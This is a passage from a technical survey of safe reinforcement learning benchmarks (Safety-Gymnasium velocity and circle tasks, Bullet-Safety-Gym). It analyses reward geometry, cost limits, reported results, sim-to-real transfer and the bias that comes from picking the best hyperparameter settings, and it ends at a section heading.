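The calculation also shows that some reported results are implausible. Ji and colleagues report that one HalfCheetah agent, trained with the PID version of the Lagrangian method, had a return of 3,337 and an average cost of 1.09. That cost means the robot broke the speed limit on about one step per episode. To raise its return from 3,210 to 3,337, it would have had to move at roughly 120 metres per second on that step. The run may have used a different speed limit, or the table may contain an error.

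Real runners fall short of the ceiling mainly because their speed fluctuates with each stride. Suppose HalfCheetah's speed is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second. To exceed the limit on only 2.5% of steps, its average speed must be 1.96 standard deviations below the limit, at 2.82 metres per second, which gives a return of about 2,820 before control costs. Cutting the permitted speeding from 25 steps to one would require an average of 2.59 and lower the return by another 230 points, whereas a perfectly steady runner would lose at most 80. Much of the task's reward therefore depends on holding a steady speed, and an agent can raise its return by smoothing its gait, without exceeding the limit more often.

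Swimmer shows the effect of fluctuating speed most clearly. The unconstrained PPO agent of Ji and colleagues had a return of only 121, which corresponds to an average forward speed of about 0.12 metres per second, roughly half the speed limit. It still exceeded the limit on 171 steps per episode because it moved in surges. An agent that moved smoothly could in principle travel faster than PPO without exceeding the limit.

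### The bonus for staying upright

HalfCheetah and Swimmer earn reward only for moving forward. The other four robots can fall, which ends the episode, and they receive a bonus for every step on which they stay upright. The bonus is 1 for Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. Humanoid receives 5, and its forward velocity counts 1.25 times. Before control costs, and ignoring the few permitted fast steps, the possible returns are:

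| Robot | Standing still for 1,000 steps | Running at the speed limit for 1,000 steps | Share of the bonus in the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,740 | 57% |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 3,342 | 30% |
| Ant | 1,000 | 3,622 | 28% |
| Humanoid | 5,000 | 6,769 | 74% |

A Humanoid that never takes a step can thus earn almost three quarters of the highest return possible within the speed limit, with a cost of zero. The unconstrained PPO agent of Ji and colleagues earned 9,118, so the normalised reward would be 0.55 for the motionless robot and about 0.74 for a perfect runner that obeys the limit. Because that difference is only about 0.19, small differences in normalised reward on Humanoid may reflect large differences in running speed, or just a few falls. The range is wider on Hopper, from 0.42 to 0.73.

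The bonus had an even larger influence on the 2020 experiment, where Humanoid's limit of 20.14 allowed a weighted average speed of only about 0.2 metres per second. FOCOPS had a return of 4,530 on this task and PPO-Lagrangian only 471, though both met the cost limit. Each upright step adds 5 to the return, so a robot that fell after roughly 95 steps would collect about 471. The largest gap between two algorithms in that experiment therefore came mostly from a difference in balance rather than speed control.

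The bonus makes falling a poor way to satisfy the constraint. Without it, falling early could be an easy way to do so, because a robot that falls within 25 steps cannot exceed a cost limit of 25.

### How hard the tasks are

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, consider the velocity tasks easier than Safety Gym's navigation tasks because they have no obstacles or random elements. They add that a high return does not depend on speed alone, and report that every algorithm they tested learned the tasks well. Ji and colleagues found that the returns of constrained algorithms differed very little on the velocity tasks but varied more on navigation tasks, where the layout changes between episodes.

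The constraint itself also seems simple. The agent directly observes the robot's velocity, which determines the cost, and the speed limit is the same everywhere and at all times. A designer who knows the limit could even remove the conflict between reward and cost by giving no extra reward for speed above it. An agent trained with an ordinary algorithm would then gain little by exceeding the limit.

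*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) provides indirect evidence on this point. Its agents had to infer the cost function from feedback. For HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, an automated evaluator labelled whole episodes as safe or unsafe, without indicating where the robot had exceeded the speed limit. The cost limit was zero, but Chirra and colleagues treated all agents that exceeded the speed limit on less than 1% of steps as equally safe.

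The table below compares their method with PPO-Lagrangian, which did receive the true cost. The figures for their method are averages over six seeds, while those for PPO-Lagrangian come from its best run, so the comparison favours PPO-Lagrangian:

| Robot | Return with inferred cost | Steps breaking the rule | Return with known cost | Steps breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,113 | 0.06% | 2,787 | 0.42% |
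| Hopper | 1,409 | 0.29% | 1,705 | 0.19% |
| Walker2d | 2,783 | 0.05% | 2,947 | 0.16% |

Agents learned the speed limit from one label per episode and still earned 76% to 94% of the return in the comparison run. In the Goal and Push tasks, which Chirra and colleagues describe as their most challenging, the evaluator had to label every step because the robot touches small obstacles only briefly. These results suggest that a speed limit is relatively easy to learn, though an experiment that changed the rule but kept the robot and reward the same would be stronger evidence.

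A task can still be hard when its constraint is easy to satisfy. Controlling Humanoid's 17 motors without falling is much harder than steering Safety Gym's Point robot, which has two. The algorithms differed clearly in the 2020 experiment. On Hopper, FOCOPS had a return of 1,953, while TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 750 and exceeded the cost limit. The smaller differences in later work may partly reflect longer training or better implementations, as well as the change in the cost. Short experiments favor algorithms that learn quickly, even if others would eventually catch up.

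The tasks' simplicity also has advantages. The cost limit is binding for all six robots. Researchers can calculate by hand the highest return an agent can earn within the limit, which is hardly possible for a cluttered navigation task with random layouts. If an agent exceeds the limit, an unlucky arrangement of obstacles can't be the reason.

Replication also takes little compute. Zhang and colleagues used runs of a million steps to test how sensitive FOCOPS is to its settings. At that length, ten seeds on all six robots take 60 million steps, fewer than a single run with the Doggo robot in the Safety Gym experiment. A research group with modest computing resources can therefore run enough seeds to tell a real difference from noise.

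These advantages may explain why the tasks remain in use. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use them to compare their algorithm, IP3O, with eight others, including FOCOPS, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. IP3O addresses the instability that often occurs near the cost limit. It adds the following term to the quantity that training minimises, where x is the estimated cost minus the limit:

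- ηx if x is zero or positive
- ηα(exp(x/α) − 1) if x is negative

The term is a penalty that grows in proportion to the excess when the estimated cost is above the limit, and a small incentive to stay safe when it is below. With α = 1, an agent whose estimated cost is 1 below the limit receives an incentive of 0.63η, and one 3 below receives 0.95η. The incentive can never exceed η, so the agent has little to gain from becoming more and more cautious. Hazra and colleagues chose this shape because an incentive that kept growing could outweigh the reward and lead to agents that are safe but fail at the task. On a velocity task, such an agent would run far more slowly than the speed limit requires.

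The velocity tasks are a good test for a method of this kind because the reward pushes a runner towards the speed limit at every step. *CRAX* keeps the basic conflict between reward and cost but sets tighter speed limits.

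## The circle task: how its reward pulls an agent out of bounds

The circle task limits where a robot may go instead of how fast it may move. The robot earns reward for running around a target circle, but parts of that circle lie outside a permitted zone, and each step outside the zone adds a cost of 1. An agent that ignores cost will therefore cross the boundary on every lap.

### The 2017 experiment

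Achiam and colleagues designed the task for the paper that introduced CPO. Their permitted zone was a strip between two parallel boundaries. There were no physical walls, so a robot could run straight across. They trained a point mass that slides over the ground, an ant and a simple humanoid with ten motors:

| | Point mass | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of target circle | 15 | 10 | 10 |
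| Boundaries at x = | ±2.5 | ±3 | ±2.5 |
| Share of target circle outside the zone | 89% | 81% | 84% |
| Steps per episode | 50–65 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Cost limit | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Seeds | 5 | 10 | 10 |

TRPO broke the limit with all three robots, so the limit was binding. CPO kept the point mass's cost almost exactly at the limit. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit, but its ant exceeded it during training. The ant stayed roughly within the limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its cost jumped before the weight had risen enough to prevent it. A robot that can barely move rarely leaves the zone, so a low cost early in training may reflect poor movement more than learned avoidance. Starting the weight at 1,000 instead of zero kept the point mass safe but substantially reduced its return.

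To leave a margin for error, Achiam and colleagues took the count of steps outside the zone and added a learned estimate of the probability that the robot would leave within the next 5 or 20 steps. They constrained this sum, and the main plots show it instead of the plain count. In a separate comparison based on the plain count, CPO nearly met the limit even without the added term.

### Reward and cost in Safety-Gymnasium

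Safety-Gymnasium's *Circle* documentation page credits the 2017 humanoid task as its model but gives a slightly different reward. For a robot at position (x, y) with velocity (v_x, v_y), at distance r from the centre of a target circle of radius r₀, the reward at each step is

[(x·v_y − y·v_x) / r] / (1 + |r − r₀|).

The part in square brackets is the tangential speed, or how fast the robot moves around the centre. It is positive for counter-clockwise motion, negative for clockwise motion and zero for driving straight towards or away from the centre. The denominator is 1 on the target circle and grows with distance from it on either side. With r₀ = 1.5, a robot that circles at 1 metre per second earns 1 per step on the target circle but only 0.5 when it is 0.5 metres from the centre.

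Level 0 has no cost. According to Safety-Gymnasium, level 1 places two walls on the x-axis and level 2 adds two more on the y-axis. The documentation describes the cost as 1 when the robot crosses a wall outward, but the cost must accrue on every step spent outside, not just once per crossing. Ji and colleagues' unconstrained PPO agent had a cost of 209 with the Car robot at level 1, and no robot could leave the zone 209 times in 500 steps.

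The task-specific observations are 16 lidar readings of the circle, with none for the walls. An agent must therefore infer the boundary's location from its own position, which makes the rule less directly observable than a speed limit.

The rule depends only on position, so it is the same for every robot. This let Chirra and colleagues infer a cost function from feedback on the Point robot and then train Doggo with it. Over three seeds, Doggo was out of bounds on 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% when it trained on the true cost. However, its return was only 2.0 with the inferred cost and 2.7 with the true one, while the PPO-Lagrangian agents of Ji and colleagues earned over 30 with the same robot. Doggo may have stayed in bounds mainly because it hardly moved.

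### The price of staying inside

How much reward an agent gives up by obeying the rule depends on the size of the circle and the position of the walls, neither of which appears on the documentation page. OpenAI's *engine.py*, which contains an earlier circle task, sets the radius to 1.5 by default. Suppose Safety-Gymnasium kept this radius and the walls stand at x = ±1.125.

Each wall cuts the target circle at two points, 41.4 degrees above and below the x-axis, because cos 41.4° = 1.125/1.5. The arc beyond each wall therefore spans 82.8 degrees, and two walls put 46% of a lap out of bounds. Four walls put 92% out of bounds, leaving only a short arc inside the zone near each corner.

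The simplest way to stay safe is to run in a smaller circle that just touches the walls. At radius 1.125, the robot is 0.375 from the target circle and earns 1/1.375, or 73%, of the full reward at the same speed.

A robot can do better by staying on the target circle where that is allowed and running along the walls elsewhere. Ji and colleagues describe the optimal path this way, as following two line segments, AD and BC, taken from the 2017 paper. Along the walls, the robot again averages about 73% of the full reward, because it is closer to the centre and part of its motion is radial. On the two free arcs, which make up 56% of the lap, it earns the full reward. Its average over the lap is therefore 0.56 × 1 + 0.44 × 0.73 = 0.88 of the full reward.

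The following table compares the paths at constant speed:

| Path | Reward relative to target circle | Steps outside, level 1 | Steps outside, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target circle | 100% | 46% | 92% |
| Smaller circle touching the walls | 73% | 0 | 0 |
| Two free arcs and two walls | 88% | 0 | 48% |
| Square with rounded corners | 77% | 0 | 0 |

At level 1, staying in bounds reduces the reward by about 12%. The usual cost limit of 25 lets the agent spend 5% of a 500-step episode out of bounds, which only reduces the loss to about 11%. On HalfCheetah, obeying the speed limit means losing more than half of PPO's return, so a normalised reward of 0.5 would be excellent there but poor on the circle task.

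Level 2 has a stricter rule but may be a less interesting test of path-finding, because the best safe path there earns only about four percentage points more than the small circle, compared with 15 at level 1.

The return also depends on speed, which the rule does not restrict. A robot on the best safe path at level 1 can earn the same return as one on the target circle by moving 14% faster. In the experiments of Ji and colleagues with the Point robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned 86% of PPO's return at a cost of 23. That return is close to what the geometry predicts if both agents move at the same speed. Several other constrained agents earned more than 1.6 times PPO's return. No path gives more reward per unit of speed than the target circle, so these agents must have moved much faster than PPO. PPO's return is therefore a poor guide to the highest return achievable.

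### Testing the assumed walls against reported costs

PPO's costs fit the assumed wall positions well. If a robot takes about 50 steps to reach the target circle and stays on it for the remaining 450, it should have a cost of about 207 at level 1 and 414 at level 2 with walls at ±1.125. Ji and colleagues' Car agent had costs of 209 and 402, and their Point agent had a cost of 203 at level 1.

The documented episode length of 500 steps is inconsistent with some of the reported costs. At level 2, PPO had costs of 736 with Ant and 831 with Racecar, a four-wheeled vehicle. Each step adds at most 1 to the cost, so those episodes must have been longer than 500 steps. If they lasted 1,000 steps, Ant was out of bounds for 42% of the steps at level 1 and 74% at level 2, and Racecar for 40% and 83%, which is again roughly what the geometry predicts.

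Doggo's costs of 829 at level 1 and 443 at level 2 would also fit 1,000-step episodes, but only if the two rows of the results table are swapped. If these three robots had longer episodes, the shared cost limit of 25 was twice as strict for them as for Point and Car, allowing 2.5% of steps out of bounds instead of 5%.

### From rllab to Safety-Gymnasium

Researchers rebuilt the circle task several times between 2017 and 2023. Achiam and colleagues used rllab, an early toolkit for reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the task for OpenAI Gym, which became far more common, and reported using the same settings as in 2017. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) used Zhang and colleagues' code.

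An earlier version of that work, *CUP* (2022), gives the same reward and cost formulas but lists a maximum episode length of 1,000 steps, compared with 500 for the ant in 2017. A limit of ten steps out of bounds would therefore be 1% of a full episode instead of 2%.

*Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) built its own point-mass version of the circle task in MuJoCo and Gym, alongside a fruit-gathering task and a cheetah with a speed limit. The paper's safe training method, combined with PPO, violated the constraint only on the circle task.

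Gronauer gathered tasks from earlier papers into *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, which uses the PyBullet simulator. *LOCU* (2026) gives the reward of its circle task as the 2017 formula multiplied by 0.1, plus a small term specific to the robot. The printed formula also has the opposite sign, so the robot earns reward for running clockwise.

OpenAI's *engine.py* also multiplies the circle reward by 0.1, but its list of constraints includes no boundary. The walls came with Safety-Gymnasium. The main differences between the versions are:

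| Version | Robots | Rewarded direction | Reward per unit of speed on the target circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achiam and colleagues, rllab | Point mass, ant, humanoid | Counter-clockwise | 10 or 15 |
| Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI Gym | Same settings as 2017 | Counter-clockwise | 10 or 15 |
| *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, PyBullet | Ball, car, drone, ant | Clockwise | 0.1 × radius |
| Safety-Gymnasium, MuJoCo | Point, Car, Racecar, Doggo, Ant | Counter-clockwise | 1, or 0.1 if it kept OpenAI's factor |

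The last column differs so much because only Safety-Gymnasium divides by r, the agent's distance from the centre. In the 2017 formula, the numerator is the tangential speed multiplied by that distance, so moving outward towards the target circle increases the numerator as well as reducing the penalty for being away from the circle. The 2017 ant would earn only 4% of the full reward by running in a small circle that touches the boundaries, compared with 73% in Safety-Gymnasium, so the original task gave the agent a far stronger incentive to go out of bounds.

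The path along AD and BC also earned much less reward there. At constant speed, the ant would earn about 30% of the full reward on a complete lap along the arcs and boundaries. It could earn about 34% by staying at one end of the strip, running along the free arc and returning on a straight line 3 units closer to the centre. These figures ignore the difficulty of tight turns, which might make the full lap better in practice. In Safety-Gymnasium, the free arcs are longer and a short loop of this kind earns much less than a full lap, so the description of the optimal path fits the newer task better than the one it came from.

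### Comparing scores from different versions

Some papers mix versions of the task. *e-COP* (2024) attributes its implementation to *Bullet-Safety-Gym* but gives the cost as 1 when x, rather than its absolute value, exceeds the boundary. As written, this formula leaves one side of the circle unrestricted and halves the share of a lap that incurs cost, though it may only be a mistake in the formula.

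The boundary in Chirra and colleagues' experiments is less clear. They attribute the task to Safety-Gymnasium and use 500-step episodes. They place the boundaries at x = ±0.7, but the documented starting area extends to ±0.8, so about one episode in eight would begin outside the zone. OpenAI's original code stops with an error if an episode starts with a cost. If Safety-Gymnasium kept that check, Chirra and colleagues would have needed to shrink the starting area too.

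Chirra and colleagues' returns also look more like those of the wider zone. With boundaries at ±0.7 and a radius of 1.5, the path along the arcs and boundaries earns only about two thirds of the full reward, so a Point robot moving as fast as Ji and colleagues' PPO agent would have a return of roughly 37. Chirra and colleagues report 45 for their best PPO-Lagrangian run, close to the 47 that Ji and colleagues obtained with the same algorithm. A faster robot could have reached 45 in the narrower zone, so the returns don't prove that the wider zone was used. It is safest to compare Chirra and colleagues' circle results only with one another.

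Returns from different suites are not comparable, because the reward formulas differ in scale and in how they depend on the radius. Normalising by PPO's return removes the difference in scale but not in geometry, which alone can move the best safe score from about a third to almost nine tenths. Costs are not directly comparable either. Being out of bounds on 10% of steps would be a large improvement in the 2017 task, where an unconstrained agent on the target circle is outside on more than 80% of steps, but a smaller one at level 1 of Safety-Gymnasium.

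A fair comparison within Safety-Gymnasium requires the same robot, level, episode length and cost limit. Results from Zhang and colleagues and from later papers that use their code are comparable if the episode lengths match. It is less certain that these results are comparable to those from 2017, because the toolkit changed even though the settings did not. *Bullet-Safety-Gym*'s circle results belong in a separate group, as do those from *CRAX*, whose circle task adds hazards.

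## Ball, car, drone and ant in Bullet-Safety-Gym

Bullet-Safety-Gym combines the circle task with a running task that has both a lane and a speed limit, and adds two tasks with obstacles or hazards. Gronauer presented it in a report in January 2022. He built it on PyBullet, which was free, because most existing suites depended on commercial software such as MuJoCo. DeepMind had weakened that reason before the report appeared by buying MuJoCo and announcing that it would open the code. Gronauer has since archived the project and refers users to Safety-Gymnasium and Safe Control Gym, but researchers still use the tasks. Hazra and colleagues tested their algorithm on the ball and the car in 2025, and researchers who train agents from recorded data use the same environments.

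### Four bodies and four tasks

The suite pairs each of four bodies with each of four tasks, which gives 16 environments. Ball is a sphere that the agent pushes across the ground. Car follows the design of MIT's RaceCar, a small four-wheeled research vehicle, and Drone that of the AscTec Hummingbird, a quadrotor. Ant has a torso and four legs. In the Circle and Run tasks the cost limit is 25 for every body, but the episodes differ in length, so the same limit allows very different shares of unsafe steps:

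| Body | What the agent controls | Longest episode | Share of steps that a limit of 25 permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Force in two directions | 250 steps | 10% |
| Car | Wheel speed and steering angle | 500 steps | 5% |
| Drone | Speed of each of four rotors | 500 steps | 5% |
| Ant | Torque at eight joints | 1,000 steps | 2.5% |

Circle is the task already described. In Reach, which resembles Safety Gym's Goal task, the robot moves to a series of goals among obstacles. The cost limit is 10 for Ball, Car and Drone and 25 for Ant, or between 2% and 4% of a full episode. In Gather, the robot collects green apples and must avoid red bombs. Rewards and costs are both rare, and the cost limit is 0.2. If each bomb adds a cost of 1, the robot may touch an average of one bomb every five episodes.

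Run comes from a 2019 paper by Chow and colleagues. The robot runs along an avenue between two boundaries that it can cross without colliding. *OASIS* (2024), which uses the task with Ball, Car and Drone, describes a reward based on the robot's progress towards a virtual target, plus a term specific to the robot. Cost accrues when the robot is outside the lane or above a speed limit that depends on its body. The total cost does not show which of these two rules the robot broke.

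The results for TRPO, trained on reward alone, give some idea of how much each rule matters. Gronauer reports cost as a multiple of the limit. Multiplying by 25 gives the number of unsafe steps, provided that each unsafe step costs 1:

| Body | TRPO's unsafe steps in Circle | TRPO's unsafe steps in Run |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 80 of 250 (32%) | 232 of 250 (93%) |
| Car | 137 of 500 (27%) | 485 of 500 (97%) |
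| Drone | 128 of 500 (26%) | 460 of 500 (92%) |
| Ant | 295 of 1,000 (30%) | 973 of 1,000 (97%) |

In Run, TRPO broke a rule on almost every step. A robot heading straight for the target is unlikely to leave the lane, so most of these violations were probably speeding. If so, Run is close to a velocity task, and the lane may mainly affect agents that have not yet learned to run straight.

In Circle, TRPO spent about 30% of its steps out of bounds with both Ball and Ant. Its cost was 3.19 times the limit with Ball but 11.8 times with Ant, because Ant's episodes are four times as long. Multiples of the limit can therefore be a misleading way to compare how unsafe two agents are. To meet the limit, Ant has to cut its unsafe steps to about a twelfth of TRPO's, while Ball only has to cut them to about a third. This may be part of the reason why TRPO-Lagrangian kept 96% of TRPO's return with Ball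 but only 74% with Ant.

### Safety only at the end of training

Gronauer tests only the final policy, after the random noise in the agent's actions has fallen to zero. As in Safety Gym, any agent that meets the cost limit ranks above any that exceeds it. Agents that meet the limit, however, are ranked only by return, regardless of violations during training.

The argument for ignoring such violations is that failures in a simulator harm nobody and even help the agent learn, so the policy needs to be safe only once it controls a real robot. Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) give this reason for ignoring violations while training their drone policy in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*. The argument is good if the robot stops learning once it leaves the simulator.

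The benchmark gives little indication of how much damage a robot would do while learning on real hardware. Gronauer acknowledges this and reports that none of the algorithms completed training without violations. He concludes that this class of methods may be unsuitable for robots that must satisfy a constraint at all times.

Testing without noise also leaves out disturbances. A drone that circles a few centimetres inside the boundary has zero cost in an exact simulation with still air, but wind or a small error in its position estimate could take it across on every lap. An agent trained with constant noise must stay some distance from the boundary to meet the limit, but one whose noise fades to zero can give up that distance towards the end of training. The procedure that made CPO meet its limit on most of these tasks might therefore also produce policies with less margin for error, though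 Gronauer did not test this.

### From simulation to real drones and cars

There appears to be no published case of a policy trained in Bullet-Safety-Gym controlling a real robot. The closest experiment is by Bullet-Safety-Gym's developer, Gronauer, with Kissel and colleagues. In *Using Simulation Optimization to Improve Zero-shot Policy Transfer of Quadrotors* (2022), they trained policies in PyBullet to fly a circle half a metre across, then ran them without further adjustment on a CrazyFlie, a 28-gram drone.

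They compared three kinds of control, in which the agent set the thrust of each motor, the drone's rate of rotation, or its angle. In the last two, a conventional controller ran the motors. For each kind, they trained three networks under each of nine combinations of simulated motor lag and delay, 81 in total. Each network flew the drone three times, for up to 20 seconds.

Direct motor control worked well only when the simulator modelled the lag and the delay accurately. With the combination closest to measurements of the real drone, the median flight lasted the full 20 seconds. Without any simulated delay, direct control did worse than either alternative. Setting the rate of rotation was the most robust choice. Drone in Bullet-Safety-Gym sets rotor speeds, which is closest to direct motor control, so its policies would probably need an accurate simulator too. Such policies can transfer to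 hardware, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Quadcopter Controller* (2024) also reports real Crazyflie flights with a policy that outputs rotor speeds. But the 2022 experiment had no cost limit, so it shows only that a policy can still fly well on a real drone, not whether it would still obey a limit.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. The car had to reach a goal, and incurred cost for hitting obstacles or leaving a rectangular area. The Go1 followed movement commands, and incurred a cost of 1 for each step in which any joint was in the outer quarter of its range. *SPiDR* first used domain randomisation, a standard technique in which the agent trains in many versions of the simulator with different physical properties. The resulting policies met the cost limit in simulation but far exceeded it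 on both real robots.

An obvious remedy is to train with a stricter cost limit than the one that applies in reality. When As and colleagues tried this with the car, the real cost fell, but not enough, even when they set the training limit to zero. The agent failed to meet that limit in simulation as well.

Their method uses several versions of the simulator to predict the next state and adds to the cost in proportion to how much the predictions disagree, so the agent learns to avoid situations in which the simulator is unreliable. Policies trained this way met the limit on both robots. The car also earned more reward than with domain randomisation alone, because driving more slowly stopped it from overshooting the goal. The experiment was small, with five real-world trials per policy for the car and ten for the Go1. Still, the violations it found are a serious problem for the argument that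 only the final policy matters, because they show that a policy that is safe at the end of simulated training can be unsafe from its first minute on hardware.

Constrained policies have also flown real drones. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), a Crazyflie flew figures of eight under a limit on its commanded angles, after training with a filter that corrects unsafe actions. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning using Distributional Representation for Trustworthy Quadrotor UAV Tracking Control* (2023) describes a policy that continued to learn on a real drone. The policy moved from simulation to the drone once its simulated cost had fallen below the limit or settled above it. The second condition is weak because it allows a policy to move to hardware while still exceeding the limit.

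Tan and colleagues' drone flew a course of 12 legs around four cylindrical obstacles and reached every goal. It completed 11 legs without a collision, but on the other it went up to 8 centimetres inside an obstacle's boundary. Tan and colleagues constrained a smooth approximation of the cost at the worst moment of the flight, whereas Bullet-Safety-Gym constrains the sum of costs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the worst-moment measure scored 0.998 at distinguishing flights with a collision from flights without one, and the sum scored 0.697.

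Summing costs works badly here because a long flight at a modest distance from obstacles can accumulate as much cost as a brief crash. This is more likely with Tan and colleagues' cost, which starts to rise before contact, than with costs of 0 or 1. Even so, the result matters for anyone who wants to apply the Circle task to a real drone. The task allows 25 steps beyond the boundary, but if the boundary represents a wall, the first step is already a crash.

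### The 2022 comparison

Gronauer compared TRPO with four constrained algorithms, including TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which were described earlier. The third, primal-dual optimisation (PDO), is another Lagrangian method, which uses its weight to combine the reward and cost gradients in a trust-region step. The fourth, projection-based constrained policy optimisation (PCPO), extends CPO by splitting each update into two steps. It first improves the reward while ignoring the limit, then moves the policy back to the nearest one predicted to meet the limit.

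Gronauer tested each constrained algorithm with nine settings, combining three policy update sizes with three values of a second parameter. For the two Lagrangian methods, this parameter was the step size of the weight on cost. For CPO and PCPO, it was a factor used in estimating how much an action adds to future cost. TRPO had two settings. Every setting ran with four seeds on each task, for a total of about 2,400 training runs. For each algorithm and task, Gronauer reports the setting with the highest return among those whose average cost met the limit, or the one with the smallest violation if none did.

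The results for the car and the drone on the circle task were:

| Algorithm | CarCircle: return / TRPO's return | CarCircle: cost / limit | DroneCircle: return / TRPO's return | DroneCircle: cost / limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.00 | 5.49 | 1.00 | 5.10 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| CPO | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| PDO | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| PCPO | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

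All four constrained algorithms met the limit on both tasks, so their ranking depends only on return. TRPO-Lagrangian was best with the car, and PDO was best with the drone. PDO's drone also spent fewer steps per episode out of bounds than TRPO-Lagrangian's (14 versus 23). PCPO was nearly as good as TRPO-Lagrangian with the car but earned only 5% of TRPO's return with the drone. Its drone still reached 93% of the cost limit, so it did not simply stay in the safe zone. A plot of cost alone would make PCPO look as good as TRPO-Lagrangian.

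TRPO-Lagrangian's 10 wins in 16 tasks include two ties at two decimal places, with PCPO in CarRun (0.23) and with CPO and PDO in AntReach (0.32). It was about as reliable as the others at meeting the cost limit, doing so on 13 tasks, compared with 13 for CPO, 12 for PDO and 14 for PCPO. Some failures were tiny. CPO's cost in CarRun was 1.02 times the limit, or about half a step too many per episode, but the strict rule treats this the same as PDO's 3.94.

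PDO had the most trouble with Run, where its cost was 3.6 to 5.7 times the limit with every body except Ant. Gronauer explains that agents in Run exceed the limit within a few updates, as soon as they learn to move, so an algorithm has to reduce cost sharply early in training. PDO's violations didn't bring it extra reward. In BallRun, it earned 18% of TRPO's return while breaking a rule on about 90 steps per episode, whereas TRPO-Lagrangian earned 25% with 13 such steps.

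Return relative to TRPO means something different in each task. In CarRun, the three algorithms at or near the limit all scored between 0.21 and 0.23, probably because they drove at about the speed limit while TRPO drove more than four times as fast. If so, a score of 0.23 may be close to the best possible. In CarReach, no constrained algorithm scored more than 0.04. Avoiding obstacles is unlikely to require a 96% loss of return, so these algorithms had probably failed to learn the task.

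### Settings that work on one task and fail on another

No setting of any algorithm consistently met the limit on all tasks. Gronauer had to tune the algorithms separately for each task and search a wide range of values to find a setting whose average cost over the four runs was within the limit. He found that constraints worsen deep reinforcement learning's known sensitivity to its settings, because handling cost adds more settings.

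The choice of optimiser for the weight on cost also affected the results. Plain gradient descent changes the weight in proportion to the current violation. Adam, a popular alternative, rescales each change by the typical size of recent ones and carries over some momentum from them. Adam made the cost swing more widely around the limit with TRPO-Lagrangian, perhaps because momentum keeps the weight rising after the cost has come down, but it reduced violations with PDO. Gronauer therefore used plain gradient descent for TRPO-Lagrangian and Adam for PDO. Using the same optimiser for both would have put one of them at a disadvantage, even if the comparison had looked fairer.

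Gronauer also describes gradually reducing the noise as crucial for meeting the limit at the end of training. A results table that lists only the algorithm therefore omits choices that can determine whether it counts as safe. He recommends that researchers compare new algorithms over whole grids of settings instead of relying on defaults.

FSRL's *Benchmarks*, a page in the documentation of a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, presents results for Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium with default settings and three seeds. Using the defaults takes much less computation than tuning each algorithm, and it avoids selecting the best results after the fact. But an algorithm may do badly in such a test only because its defaults suit other tasks.

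### Why the best of nine settings looks too good

Gronauer's approach has the opposite weakness, because he chose the best setting by its results on four seeds and then reported those same results. The chosen setting is probably a good one, but luck probably also improved its reported results.

Suppose that all nine settings of an algorithm have a true average score of 0.70, and that single runs scatter around this with a standard deviation of 0.10. The average of four runs then has a standard error of 0.05. The highest of nine such averages is expected to be about 0.77, which overstates the true score by 0.07. This bias is larger than the gap between PDO and TRPO-Lagrangian on DroneCircle. With only two settings, as for TRPO, the expected maximum is 0.73. The bias is also smaller if one setting is far better than the rest, because luck then hardly affects which one scores highest.

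The effect on safety can be more serious. If an algorithm's true average cost is 27 with every setting, it is always above the limit of 25. But if single runs have a standard deviation of 6, the average of four runs has a standard error of 3, and each setting has about a one in four chance of appearing to meet the limit. With nine settings, the probability that at least one appears to meet it is 93%, so the table would almost certainly list the algorithm as safe.

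The published results show signs of this. Of the 64 costs reported for constrained algorithms, 28 lie between 0.90 and 1.00 times the limit and only five between 1.01 and 1.10. With random error alone, the costs of well-tuned Lagrangian methods would fall above and below the limit about equally often. Choosing only among settings that appear to meet the limit removes most of the results just above it. Switching off the noise for the final test could also lower costs slightly, so selection may not explain the whole imbalance.

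All four constrained algorithms had the same number of settings, which makes the comparison among them fairer, but algorithms whose results vary more between seeds still gain more from selection. Gronauer found that every algorithm struggled to respect the limit consistently across runs.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the problem maximisation bias and describes a common remedy, in which the researcher chooses a setting, tests it on new seeds and reports only the new results. This gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen setting, though that setting may not be the best one. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, also recommend separate seeds for tuning and testing, after finding that how good a setting looks can depend strongly on the seed.

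Testing settings on new seeds does not help much if they were chosen mostly by luck. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments that chose settings with three seeds and then tested them with 250. The experiments' conclusions still varied widely. A researcher with a limited budget may therefore do better to try fewer settings with more seeds each.

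A second stage would have been feasible for Bullet-Safety-Gym. Testing the chosen setting of each of the five algorithms on all 16 tasks with ten new seeds would have taken 800 runs, about a third of the number Gronauer had already used for tuning.

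## Safety-Gymnasium's 2023 comparison of algorithms

Gronauer tuned every algorithm separately for every task. Ji and colleagues presented their comparison at NeurIPS in 2023. They gave each algorithm one list of settings for all of Safety-Gymnasium's tasks and enlarged the neural networks only for Ant and Doggo in navigation. The results are three years old, but researchers still use the code and settings behind them.

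### Eight constrained algorithms on 26 tasks

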